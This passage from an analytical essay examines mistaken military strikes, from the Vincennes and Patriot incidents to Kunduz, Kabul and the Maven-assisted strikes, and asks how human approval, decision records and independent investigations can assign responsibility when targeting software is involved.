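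The crew had chances to correct the label. One officer stood up and said the aircraft might be commercial, and the captain, Will Rogers, raised a hand in acknowledgement. A sailor checked the airline schedule but did not find the flight. Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* attributes the oversight partly to the dark room, a change of time zone and the flight's late departure.

In the last minute, a petty officer repeatedly called out that the aircraft was descending, although his console would have shown it climbing. Rogers's air-warfare adviser passed this on without checking his own console. The large screen could not show height in real time, and Rogers was mainly watching the gunboats. Navy medical specialists suggested that stress had led the petty officer to distort the data to fit the attack he expected. They called this "scenario fulfillment".

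This was almost the reverse of automation bias. Fogarty thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data. Aegis had not identified the aircraft as an airliner, and Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, stressed that nobody had ever advertised it as able to identify aircraft types. But it showed the correct altitude, and the people relaying its data to Rogers gave him a false one.

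Rogers had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, said Rogers really had less than a minute to decide. Rogers had earlier planned to fire when the aircraft was 20 nautical miles away, but held off because his ship had detected no radar signals from it.

His superior, the commander of the task force, had agreed to that plan on condition that Rogers first warned the aircraft. The commander had no live data link and could not check what Rogers told him, so his agreement relied on Rogers's information alone. The USS Sides, about 18 miles away, could have provided a better check because it was tracking the aircraft on its own radar. Two of its crew recalled judging that the aircraft was an Iranian pilgrimage flight and telling their tactical action officer, who did not remember hearing this.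 The ship's captain judged that the aircraft was not a threat, but no one ordered the Vincennes to hold fire.

Fogarty recommended no disciplinary action. Crist nevertheless gave the air-warfare adviser a non-punitive letter of censure for failing to verify his information. Crowe opposed the letter, and Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci had it withdrawn. Crist believed the report that the aircraft was descending might have been pivotal. Crowe thought it was unlikely to have decided the outcome, since a climbing aircraft could still attack. Crowe may be right about Rogers's decision, but Crist has the stronger case about the adviser, who could have checked the altitude at a glance and whose job was to give the captain reliable information.

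The recordings were essential to finding out what had happened. The Pentagon had first told the public that the aircraft was diving, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. Investigators could establish where the airliner was, but they could not extract the display system's data. As a result, they could not determine what the people who approved the shot (Rogers, his adviser and the tactical action officer) had done at their consoles, or exactly what their displays had shown.

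### Patriot, 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. The first was a British Tornado returning to Kuwait on 22 March, and both crew died. In April another battery shot down a US Navy fighter, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reports that a third battery mistakenly tracked an American fighter, which bombed the radar. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put friendly fire at 18 per cent of Patriot engagements. That matches two aircraft in eleven engagements, if the other nine were the Iraqi missiles that Patriots appear to have shot down.

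The Patriot system classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. Reporting the Royal Air Force inquiry to Parliament, British defence minister Caplin (2004) said that the aircraft's identification transponder had failed, the classification criteria were too wide and the rules of engagement were not robust enough. The Cove explains that the criteria covered missiles from around the world, so a fast, descending aircraft could meet them. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Military Aircraft Accident Summary* also lists the crew's training, the firing doctrine and "autonomous Patriot battery operation" among the causes.

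"Autonomous" here means that a battery is working apart from the wider air-defence network, not that the weapon fires by itself. FlightGlobal reports that vital communications equipment was still on its way to the Gulf. A person approved this shot. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found the crew had fired in perceived self-defence, within the rules and without negligence.

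The Tornado was destroyed three minutes after the system classified it, according to The Cove. The system's crew had more time than Rogers had for his final decision, but little information they could use to challenge the classification. Their screen showed a missile coming straight at them, and the aircraft's failure to answer the identification signal seemed to confirm it. Another minute with the same screen would probably not have changed the outcome, but a link to someone tracking returning aircraft might have.

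The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, reviewed the Patriot's performance in the war. It found that the operating procedure was "largely automatic" and that operators had learned to trust the system, MIT Technology Review reports. The board also thought troops should have had a greater role in choosing targets, according to SpaceNews. Training had left crews poorly prepared for that role. According to an Army briefing cited in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), twelve years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had weakened officers' ability to keep track of friendly and enemy aircraft.

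A good reason to automate a defence against ballistic missiles is that a slow decision can kill the people the battery protects. But crews in Iraq worked with many coalition aircraft overhead, where a false alarm was a much greater danger. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*, the board called the underlying problem "not exactly a surprise" and could not understand why nobody had fixed it. That criticism applies more to the people who approved the system and its settings than to the crew who fired.

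### Missiles that fly for an hour

A Tomahawk cruise missile travels at about 880 kilometres an hour, so commanders have about an hour to change their minds if the target is 880 kilometres away. Newer Tomahawks have a two-way satellite link through which operators can redirect them in flight. If a missile has no link, the decision to launch it is the last one commanders can make about it. It is unclear whether anyone could have redirected the missiles that struck Minab.

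A missile's one-hour flight is useful only if somebody is watching the target and can get a message through in time. Suppose operators can redirect the missile until 5 minutes before impact. Thirty minutes after launch, a drone crew sees children entering the target building. The warning takes 10 minutes to reach the commander, who needs 5 minutes to decide, and the new instruction takes 2 minutes to send. The missile turns away 47 minutes after launch, with 8 minutes to spare. If the warning has to pass through another headquarters and takes 20 minutes instead of 10, the instruction arrives 2 minutes too late.

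A commander can prevent that delay by letting the drone crew order the diversion themselves and by choosing, before launch, a safe place for the missile to land. This would have been feasible for many of the fixed targets on the first day of the war with Iran, although there may not have been enough drones to watch all of them.

### Drones that lose their link

Small attack drones leave far less time. Radio jamming or low ground often cuts a drone's connection to its operator shortly before impact. Manufacturers have responded with terminal guidance, in which software steers the drone for the last part of its flight. The operator selects a target on the video, and the drone keeps following that target after the video cuts out.

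Just Security reports that people largely piloted early versions of the American Switchblade 600 until the final dive, but that the weapon could pursue a selected target without a link to its operator. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 attack on airfields deep inside Russia, operators picked the final targets on their screens. The drones could adjust their course after losing the signal and detonate on their own. Russia's V2U, which appeared in February 2025, can reportedly select its own targets.

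A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers 500 metres in 18 seconds. If its link fails 500 metres from the target, nobody can call off the strike in that time. This matters little when the target is a bomber parked on a runway, but a soldier may surrender in those 18 seconds, or a bus may stop beside a targeted truck. Because the operator may be unable to intervene after selecting the target, a commander should treat that selection as the final approval and require the same checks as for releasing a bomb.

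Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 classes such a drone as semi-autonomous if an operator has selected the target. The category also includes "fire and forget" missiles that find their target after launch, provided that crews use tactics that make it likely that only selected targets are in the seeker's "acquisition basket", the area it searches when it switches on. The person who approves the launch therefore needs to know what else is in that area.

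A drone without a link cannot get more input from its operator, so the directive requires it to break off if it runs past the intended time or area. The directive does not require it to break off merely because the link has failed, so designers and commanders must choose what it does in that case. Continuing makes sense against a tank in open country, but near homes the default should be to break off, even though jamming the link would then protect some real targets.

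The law requires feasible precautions in the choice of weapon, but it does not require every weapon to have an abort function. An artillery shell, for example, cannot be recalled. Quéguiner argues that a force which owns precise weapons must use them when that is practically possible. When civilians are likely to enter the area during a weapon's flight, the same reasoning supports choosing one that someone can stop.

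### When a veto is real

Rogers practised what the Navy calls "command by negation", in which subordinates act unless the commander overrules them. This works well for routine decisions, but it treats silence as consent, so a commander who is watching gunboats, or has forty strikes on a screen, may approve an attack by not noticing it.

| Person with a veto | Could they still stop the attack? | Did they have separate evidence? | Value of the veto |
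|---|---|---|---|
| NATO pilot who saw the church | Yes | Yes, a direct view | Real |
| Task force commander, Vincennes | Yes | No live data | Nominal |
| Patriot crew, Tornado | Yes | Very little beyond their own display | Mostly nominal |
| Missile controller with live drone footage | Until the cut-off | Yes | Real if warnings arrive in time |
| Drone operator after the link fails | No | Possibly | None |

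Someone outside the chain of command may have the best evidence that a strike is a mistake, as hospital staff did when they telephoned during the attack at Kunduz in 2015. An armed force needs a number that such people can call, answered by an officer who can halt the strike without first establishing who made the mistake. Wrongly suspending an attack on a fixed target usually wastes some time and perhaps a missile. Holding fire wrongly is much more dangerous when an enemy missile may be approaching, so a ship's captain cannot follow the same rule.

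### Each shot, or an area, a time and a target type

Commanders can approve every shot, or they can approve attacks on one type of target within a set area and time. The second method lets a weapon search for targets nobody has yet seen. Under Directive 3000.09, a weapon used this way is autonomous and normally needs senior review.

An invented example shows what such an approval involves. Armed drones search a road for military trucks, and their software mistakes 2 per cent of civilian trucks for military ones. If 50 civilian trucks pass each hour, the software will wrongly pick out an average of one an hour. A 15-minute approval would therefore lead to an average of 0.25 wrong attacks, and a four-hour approval to 4, if there are enough drones. During a night curfew, when only 5 civilian trucks pass each hour, a four-hour approval would lead to an average of 0.4. The commander who sets the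 time and place can foresee these numbers and is responsible for accepting them.

Approving each shot could prevent many of these mistakes, since an operator might see that a truck is carrying furniture. It also lets an investigator identify who approved each attack. But Rogers and the Patriot crew each approved an individual shot with little time and poor evidence. A commander who spends a day studying traffic on the road before approving a 15-minute search may exercise more judgement than an operator who accepts each label within seconds, as some people did in laboratory studies.

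When approving the search, the commander cannot know that refugees will later start using the road. An approval by area and time therefore needs an observer with a live view and the power to stop the search, because otherwise nobody can carry out the duty to cancel. If the drones will be out of contact, the commander should approve only an area and a period in which civilians are very unlikely to appear, such as a stretch of open sea for ten minutes. An observer who ignores plainly visible refugees is accountable for doing so, but if nobody could see the refugees, the commander is accountable for sending the drones there.

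## What investigations found, and who was held responsible

After a strike hits the wrong people, an investigator has to work back from the weapon's release through the nomination, the target file and the rules to find the decision that went wrong. Armed forces and intelligence agencies have done this for many strikes in which people approved every step. In five of the best-known cases, the published findings do not list AI as a cause, and punishment ranged from dismissal to none.

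### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade, 1999

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air war over Kosovo, an American B-2 bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people and wounding 20. The intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav military supply agency about 300 metres away. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had nominated the headquarters as a target, although it did not normally assemble complete target files by itself.

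George Tenet, the CIA's director, explained the error to Congress that July in *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999). He said an intelligence officer had the headquarters' street address but needed coordinates, and none of the officer's three maps showed the building. The officer used a land-navigation method that gives only an approximate position, and picked the wrong building. Officials reviewed the target nomination at three CIA meetings, but no one asked about the method.

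The file contained no warning that the location was uncertain, so reviewers at US European Command and the Joint Staff assumed the location was accurate. Their check was circular because they compared the coordinates on the target sheet with what an analyst had already entered in the database. Every database that listed the embassy still placed it at its old site, about four miles away. Nobody consulted the American officials who had visited the new building several times.

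Another CIA officer, who heard of the nomination by chance, remembered that the headquarters was a block away and called the task force in Naples three days before the strike. That evening the officer found information that supported this, but left for a training course without passing it on. When the officer called again on 7 May, the bomber was already on its way. Staff in Naples thought the caller meant that the building was still a legitimate target, even if it was not the headquarters.

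A committee that reviewed the air campaign for the prosecutor of the ICTY found that the embassy was clearly a civilian object, but recommended no criminal investigation. It held that the aircrew was not responsible because others had given them the wrong target. It also thought it inappropriate to hold senior leaders criminally responsible, because officials of another agency had misinformed them. This reasoning is fair to the aircrew, but the committee cleared both the aircrew and the senior leaders while saying little about the people between them in the targeting chain.

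The CIA punished some of those people itself. According to *CIA-EMBASSY*, a Voice of America report (Swan, 2000), it dismissed one mid-level employee in April 2000 and gave administrative punishments to six others, including a senior officer and four managers. The six could not receive raises or promotions for a year. *Spokesman on the Briefing by the US on its review results* (2000), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, puts the number of officers sanctioned at eight. All the reported sanctions were against CIA staff, although military reviewers had passed the same file.

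A lawyer for one of the reprimanded men called them scapegoats for a failure of the system. He had some grounds, since Tenet had told Congress that the CIA had no procedural guidelines for officers who worked on targets and that senior managers gave them little direction. But an officer who knows a method is approximate can write that in the file without a rule requiring it.

### The Kunduz hospital, 2015

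At about 2.08 a.m. on 3 October 2015, an American AC-130 gunship opened fire on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, run by the charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF). The crew thought they were attacking a Taliban-held building about 400 metres away, and the hospital roughly matched that building's description. MSF had given American officials the correct coordinates, and staff had entered them on the no-strike list, but the crew had no ready access to the list in flight. These details come from a US Central Command memo, *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan*.

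MSF began alerting American officials at about 2.19. The messages passed through several headquarters before the special forces commander on the ground realised what was happening and stopped the attack at about 2.38. The attack lasted 30 minutes, 19 of them after the first warning. Investigators counted at least 30 dead, and MSF later put the number at 42.

The American commander in Afghanistan, General John Campbell, concluded that some personnel had broken both the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. But nobody had known that the building was a hospital, and CENTCOM (2016) stated that the label "war crimes" is "typically reserved for intentional acts", which is close to the Rome Statute's standard. Under the ICTY's wider standard, a prosecutor would also have asked whether anyone had consciously accepted the risk of hitting a protected building.

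The investigation identified sixteen service members for possible discipline. One was a two-star general, according to *US General* (2016), an Associated Press report published by Talking Points Memo. Commanders removed one officer from command and gave others reprimands, counselling or retraining. Three of the aircrew had to go before boards that reviewed their flight certification. Eckel's *Pentagon says Afghan hospital strike not a war crime* (2016) reported that nobody faced a court-martial.

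According to the CENTCOM memo, senior commanders chose administrative measures because the errors were unintentional and equipment had failed. But they could have brought charges for negligent dereliction of duty under Article 92, which does not require intent, so the lack of intent does not fully explain their decision.

Campbell's other orders dealt more directly with the steps that had failed. Aircraft now have the no-strike list on board before take-off, and MSF received contact details for the American command centre.

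### Baghuz, 2019, and Kabul, 2021

On 18 March 2019, near the Syrian town of Baghuz, a Kurdish-led force fighting the Islamic State asked for American air support. The American ground force commander "received confirmation that no civilians were in the strike area" and authorised the attack, according to The Times of Israel's *Pentagon clears officer over 2019 Syria strike that killed civilians*. But civilians were there, and Common Dreams reported that an initial assessment put the dead at around 70.

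In November 2021, after The New York Times alleged a cover-up, the defence secretary ordered a new review by General Michael Garrett. He led a committee of 20 people, four of them generals, according to U.S. Army Forces Command's *Review of the Civilian Casualty Incident* (2022). In its final count of 56 dead, the Pentagon classed 52 as enemies and four, a woman and three children, as civilians. Another 15 civilians were wounded. Washington Examiner's *Pentagon investigation of 2019 Syrian strike concludes with no disciplinary action* adds that 51 of the 52 people classed as enemies were adult men.

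Human Rights Watch (2022) objected that the Pentagon had given no evidence for this classification and had apparently counted every adult man as a combatant. If so, the official figure of four is closer to a count of the women and children killed than of all the civilians killed. Outsiders cannot check this because the full review is classified.

Garrett found no violation of the law of war or the rules of engagement. The commander had relied on incomplete and inaccurate data "through no fault of his own", according to the report, as quoted in The Washington Times (2022). That may be fair to the commander, but somebody gave the false assurance that no civilians were present, and nobody was disciplined for that either. Garrett also found that failures at several levels of command had delayed reports of civilian casualties. A critic quoted by Common Dreams, speaking for the "worker bees involved",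 said there had been no reporting at all.

On 29 August 2021, during the evacuation of Kabul, American drones followed a white car for about eight hours because analysts believed it was part of an IS bomb plot. The driver worked for an aid organisation. The missile strike that followed killed ten civilians, seven of them children.

The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, interviewed 29 people, 22 of them directly involved in the strike, according to Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021). He blamed "execution errors", poor communication and confirmation bias (the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes). Kaufman and Liebermann, in *Air Force review of Kabul strike that killed 10 civilians*, report that he also found evidence that children were at the site two minutes before launch, which the people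 watching live had missed.

Said found no violation of law and no criminal negligence by any individual. Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021) quotes him describing "an aggregate process breakdown, in which many people are involved". The Hill's *Pentagon review finds no criminal negligence in Afghan drone strike* reports that he recommended no discipline but left the decision to commanders. In December the Pentagon announced that it would punish nobody.

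Said's caution about hindsight is sensible, since he studied the data for weeks and the strike cell had hours. But the strike cell still had far more time than the captain of the USS Vincennes, who had minutes. The phrase "aggregate process breakdown" describes how several errors combined, but not whether each person acted reasonably. Someone first linked the car to the plot, and others passed that judgement on. A prosecutor would have to examine each of those decisions separately.

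### The World Central Kitchen convoy, 2024

On the night of 1 April 2024, Israeli drones hit three cars belonging to the American food charity World Central Kitchen in Gaza, one after another over about four minutes. The strikes killed seven aid workers. The charity had coordinated its movements with the Israeli military, but the details had not reached the people directing the drones.

The Israeli military published the findings of its inquiry four days later. Those who approved the attack had believed the cars carried armed Hamas members. The inquiry called this a mistaken identification, and found errors in decision-making and a breach of the military's own operating procedures.

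The military dismissed two officers from their posts, a major in charge of the brigade's fire support and a reserve colonel who was its chief of staff. It reprimanded the brigade commander, the division commander and the general in charge of Southern Command. The military's chief lawyer received the findings, but the announcement included no criminal charges. World Central Kitchen asked for an independent investigation.

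### Who was punished

| Strike | Deaths | What failed | Who was punished | Highest rank | Prosecutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade, 1999 | 3 | Target file: wrong location | One CIA employee dismissed, six others given lesser punishments | Senior CIA officer | None |
| Kunduz, 2015 | 42, according to MSF | Release: wrong building, slow halt | Members of the aircrew, ground force and command | Two-star general | None |
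| Baghuz, 2019 | 56 in the official count | Release: false assurance about civilians | Nobody | None | None |
| Kabul, 2021 | 10 | Nomination and release: wrong identification | Nobody | None | None |
| World Central Kitchen, 2024 | 7 | Release: wrong identification, broken procedures | Two brigade officers dismissed, three commanders reprimanded | Major general | None announced with the findings |

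The table only partly supports the view that responsibility falls on whoever is nearest the trigger. The Belgrade aircrew were not blamed, and the CIA dismissed someone who had worked on a file thousands of kilometres away. In the Kunduz and World Central Kitchen cases, those punished included generals as well as people close to the weapons release. The Israeli sanctions were harshest at brigade level and milder above it.

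When many people contribute to an error, it is easier to punish nobody. Said's description of Kabul fits this well, as does the finding that the Baghuz commander was blameless because his information was wrong. But punishment is still possible in such cases. Many people also contributed to the errors at Belgrade and Kunduz, and superiors punished seven of them over Belgrade and sixteen over Kunduz.

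Punishment seems to depend more on whether investigators found that someone had broken a rule. At Kunduz and in Gaza, the inquiries found that people had broken orders or procedures, which gave commanders specific violations to punish. At Baghuz and Kabul, investigators found no violation. Belgrade is the exception, because the CIA punished people who had no written procedure to break.

The victims' influence may also affect whether anyone is punished. China's government demanded punishment, and the two charities could attract worldwide attention, while the families at Baghuz and Kabul had no comparable backing. But American officials had also treated the Baghuz and Kabul strikes as urgent and defensive, which makes leniency more likely whoever the victims are. Five famous cases are not enough to separate the effect of the victims' influence from the other explanations.

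None of the announcements describes a sanction for writing bad rules, choosing poor equipment or neglecting a database. Yet Tenet told Congress that managers had routinely given database maintenance a low priority and often cut it first when resources were short. He accepted ultimate responsibility for the intelligence failure and remained director for five more years.

Targeting software could lead an inquiry to either outcome. If the log contains only a name and a time, the major may take all the blame. If investigators also find a poor threshold, old phone data and a rushed targeting cell, they may call the strike on the phone repairers' house an aggregate breakdown and punish nobody. To avoid both outcomes, they need records that connect each fault to the person who could have corrected it.

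### What a decision record should contain

A memo in CIA's *IG Investigation of Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999) shows how much information an investigator can lack even when a case involves one building and a small group of people. Five months after the bombing, the board deciding on punishments had the inspector general's report but still had to ask who normally gave an officer assignments, how others reviewed the work, and whether anyone had passed on doubts about the location. It also asked for a copy of an email inviting staff to the meeting where they discussed the target.

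Software that makes thousands of nominations would multiply such questions, but it could also record most of the answers automatically.

| What to record | What it helps an investigator establish |
|---|---|
| Software version, settings and threshold | Who approved this version, and whether the building would have been on the list the day before |
| The output and its score | Whether software or a person first proposed the target, and how strongly |
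| Sources behind the output, with dates | Whether the data was old, and whether several checks relied on one entry |
| What the approver's screen showed | Which warnings and images the approver could have noticed |
| Time spent and files opened | Whether the approver examined any separate evidence |
| The approver's reason, and any doubts | What the approver believed, and whether the belief was reasonable |
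| Later warnings, and who received them | Whether someone could still have stopped the attack |

Suppose the record for the phone repairers' house shows a score of 0.91 and phone data nine days old. It also shows that the major had the summary open for 12 seconds, never opened the footage, and gave "meets criteria" as the reason. That fits the careless major better than the suspicious one. If the record shows that the major opened a note saying the phones might belong to customers, read it for 20 seconds and then approved, a prosecutor has some evidence of recklessness. If every officer in the cell spends about 12 seconds on each nomination, the investigator should look at the colonel who set the pace.

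With hindsight and weeks to study a recording, an investigator will see things that the approver had no chance to see. Saving the display exactly as it appeared, at its original resolution and speed, allows a fairer judgement. Fogarty's inquiry into the Vincennes lacked such a record. The record-keeping rule in the Senate defence bill would cover only part of what the table lists.

Storage should not be a serious obstacle. If each record took 10 megabytes, a month with 13,000 strikes would produce 130 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. Records of rejected nominations would add to this, but investigators need them to see whether reviewers ever refused anything. Officers' time is a more serious constraint, because speaking a reason aloud for ten seconds on each of thirty nominations an hour takes five minutes of that hour.

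Officers under pressure may also enter the same reason every time. A commander can still learn something from that repetition, but not what an officer thought about a particular house. A better prompt would ask for the strongest evidence that the target might be civilian. Tenet similarly concluded from Belgrade that the nomination of a target in a city should state how confident the nominators are about its location and what evidence they used.

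### "No way of knowing"

The American military may not be able to tell whether AI played a part in a particular strike. On the night of 2 February 2024, American aircraft attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, said later that month that machine-learning software from Project Maven had helped identify the targets. One of the strikes, on a parked car in Iraq, killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing a few metres away. The military later accepted that it had killed a civilian and sent the family a letter of condolence.

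Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a joint investigation with The Independent, examined whether AI had contributed to the error. A Central Command spokesperson first replied that an internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point", but then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of the 85 that Moore had described.

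Airwars takes the second answer to mean that the military cannot tell which strikes relied on AI. The quoted words are narrower than that, and another office may hold records that the spokesperson could not match to this strike. But if the military cannot say whether the strike was one of those Moore described, its first answer means little. Investigators may have found no sign of AI because they did not look for it. Airwars says it has read hundreds of American assessments of civilian harm, and that none examined the technology used to select the target.

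Even a clear record that Maven found the car would not prove that Maven caused al-Rawi's death. The software might have identified the car correctly while a person failed to notice the student beside it. An investigator would also need the footage and the collateral damage estimate.

Labelling AI's contribution appears feasible. According to Airwars, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency uses AI so routinely that it has created a standard notice for AI-generated intelligence products. The military could require that notice to stay with the information when staff copy it into a target file and when a commander orders the strike.

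Without such a label, AI's part in a strike can remain hidden for years. In October 2019, during the American raid on the IS leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi at Barisha in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. A man named Barakat lost an arm, and his two companions died. He said they were farm labourers on their way home. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) recounts that Maven's role became public only in 2026, in Katrina Manson's book. Whether the detection was a success, as it had earlier seemed, depends on who was in the vehicle.

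### Civilian deaths in Somalia before and after Maven

Shabibi's article, which The Intercept also published as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, looks for a wider effect. According to Manson, Maven's object-recognition software reached an air base in Somalia in December 2017. Airwars compared its records of alleged American strikes in Somalia in the two years before that date and the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of the article, gives these figures:

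| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the extra civilian deaths, 35 of 54, came from the increase in strikes. At the earlier average of 0.39 civilian deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The other 19 extra deaths came from a rise in that average to 0.52.

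The change in the share of strikes that harmed civilians is less certain. About 9 of 64 strikes harmed civilians before and just over 30 of 153 did after, a difference that could plausibly be due to chance.

Three other changes around the same time could each have raised the number of strikes, the harm per strike, or both. President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which removed the requirement of near certainty that no civilians would be harmed. His administration also let commanders lower in the chain approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors. The Intercept acknowledges these other causes and says that drawing firm conclusions is "nigh impossible" because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI.

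The death counts also have limits. Airwars relies largely on local reports and, according to The Intercept (2020), grades a report "fair" if two or more credible sources support it and American forces probably or certainly acted nearby on that date. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* lists at least 91 civilian deaths since 2007 from reports graded fair or confirmed, but the study's two periods alone add up to at least 104. The study therefore probably included weaker reports, unless Airwars has since revised its records. The official American figure in the same source, 5, is hard to believe, but the true number may not be close to Airwars' either.

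The study's more modest conclusion is sound, as the Somalia data does not support advocates' claims that Maven makes targeting more accurate and reduces harm. The data also does not show that Maven caused the additional deaths. If the military recorded AI use for each strike, researchers could compare strikes with and without Maven in the same months and under the same rules, which would remove much of the uncertainty.

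In 2025, US Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm from its air strikes in Somalia, and it carried out at least 104 strikes there in 2026, according to DeCamp's *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (2026). A legal duty to report can counter such secrecy. In August 2026, in a report required by Congress, the United States accepted that two attacks in Yemen the year before had killed more than 140 civilians, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026).

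### Who should investigate

The Geneva Conventions require states to search for people accused of grave breaches and either try them or hand them over to another state for trial. Article 87 of Additional Protocol I also requires commanders who learn that subordinates have broken the Conventions or the Protocol to start disciplinary or criminal proceedings where appropriate.

These duties depend on some sign of a violation, but after a mistaken strike that sign may not appear until somebody has investigated. A commander cannot know whether the major was careless, reckless or deceived before seeing the records. The armed force should therefore preserve every record of the strike and begin a factual inquiry as soon as it receives a credible report of civilian deaths, and it can leave the decision about possible crimes until later.

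A military's own investigators know its procedures and can see classified material. At Kunduz they visited the hospital, interviewed more than 65 witnesses and collected over 3,000 pages of evidence. Campbell brought in three generals from outside Afghanistan to lead the investigation, but he also approved their findings and decided most of the punishments, so nobody involved was well placed to question his own orders. The Defense Department rejected calls for an independent investigation.

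Outside investigators have less access to information. The ICTY prosecutor's committee relied essentially on public documents and did not interview anyone who had directed or carried out NATO's bombing. When the prosecutor's office asked NATO specific questions, NATO gave general answers. The committee still tended to assume that NATO's press statements were reliable, which was a weak basis for deciding against an investigation.

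Moving the inquiry outside the strike's chain of command helps, though it may not change the result. After Kabul, the defence secretary ordered Said's review because Central Command had conducted the first one. Said reached largely the same conclusions, according to Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike*. That agreement may mean the first review was right, but the public can't check because the full report is classified. The Minab inquiry also went to an outside general, and its findings were still secret in late November 2026.

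Independence is also harder to achieve when software is involved, because the people who approved it often work in a different part of the government from the officers involved in the strike. A general from another command is independent of those officers, but may be reluctant to find fault with the under secretaries who approved the system. For AI-assisted strikes, the investigator should be independent of everyone who approved the system, the rules, the file, the nomination or the release. In the United States, the Pentagon's inspector general is closer to this standard than a serving officer, and Congress could give an outside body the same access to classified records. Contracts should also require the software's supplier to preserve its logs and hand them over.

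The inquiry's findings also have to reach the people still using the software. The Red Cross has recommended reviews after operations, and retesting or suspending an AI system when doubts arise about its reliability, safety or legality, according to Hudson. Punishment may take most of a year, as it did for the CIA's staff. But if investigators learn within a week that the software mistakes repair shops for command posts, they should tell every unit that uses it by the end of that day, even if they have not decided who was at fault.
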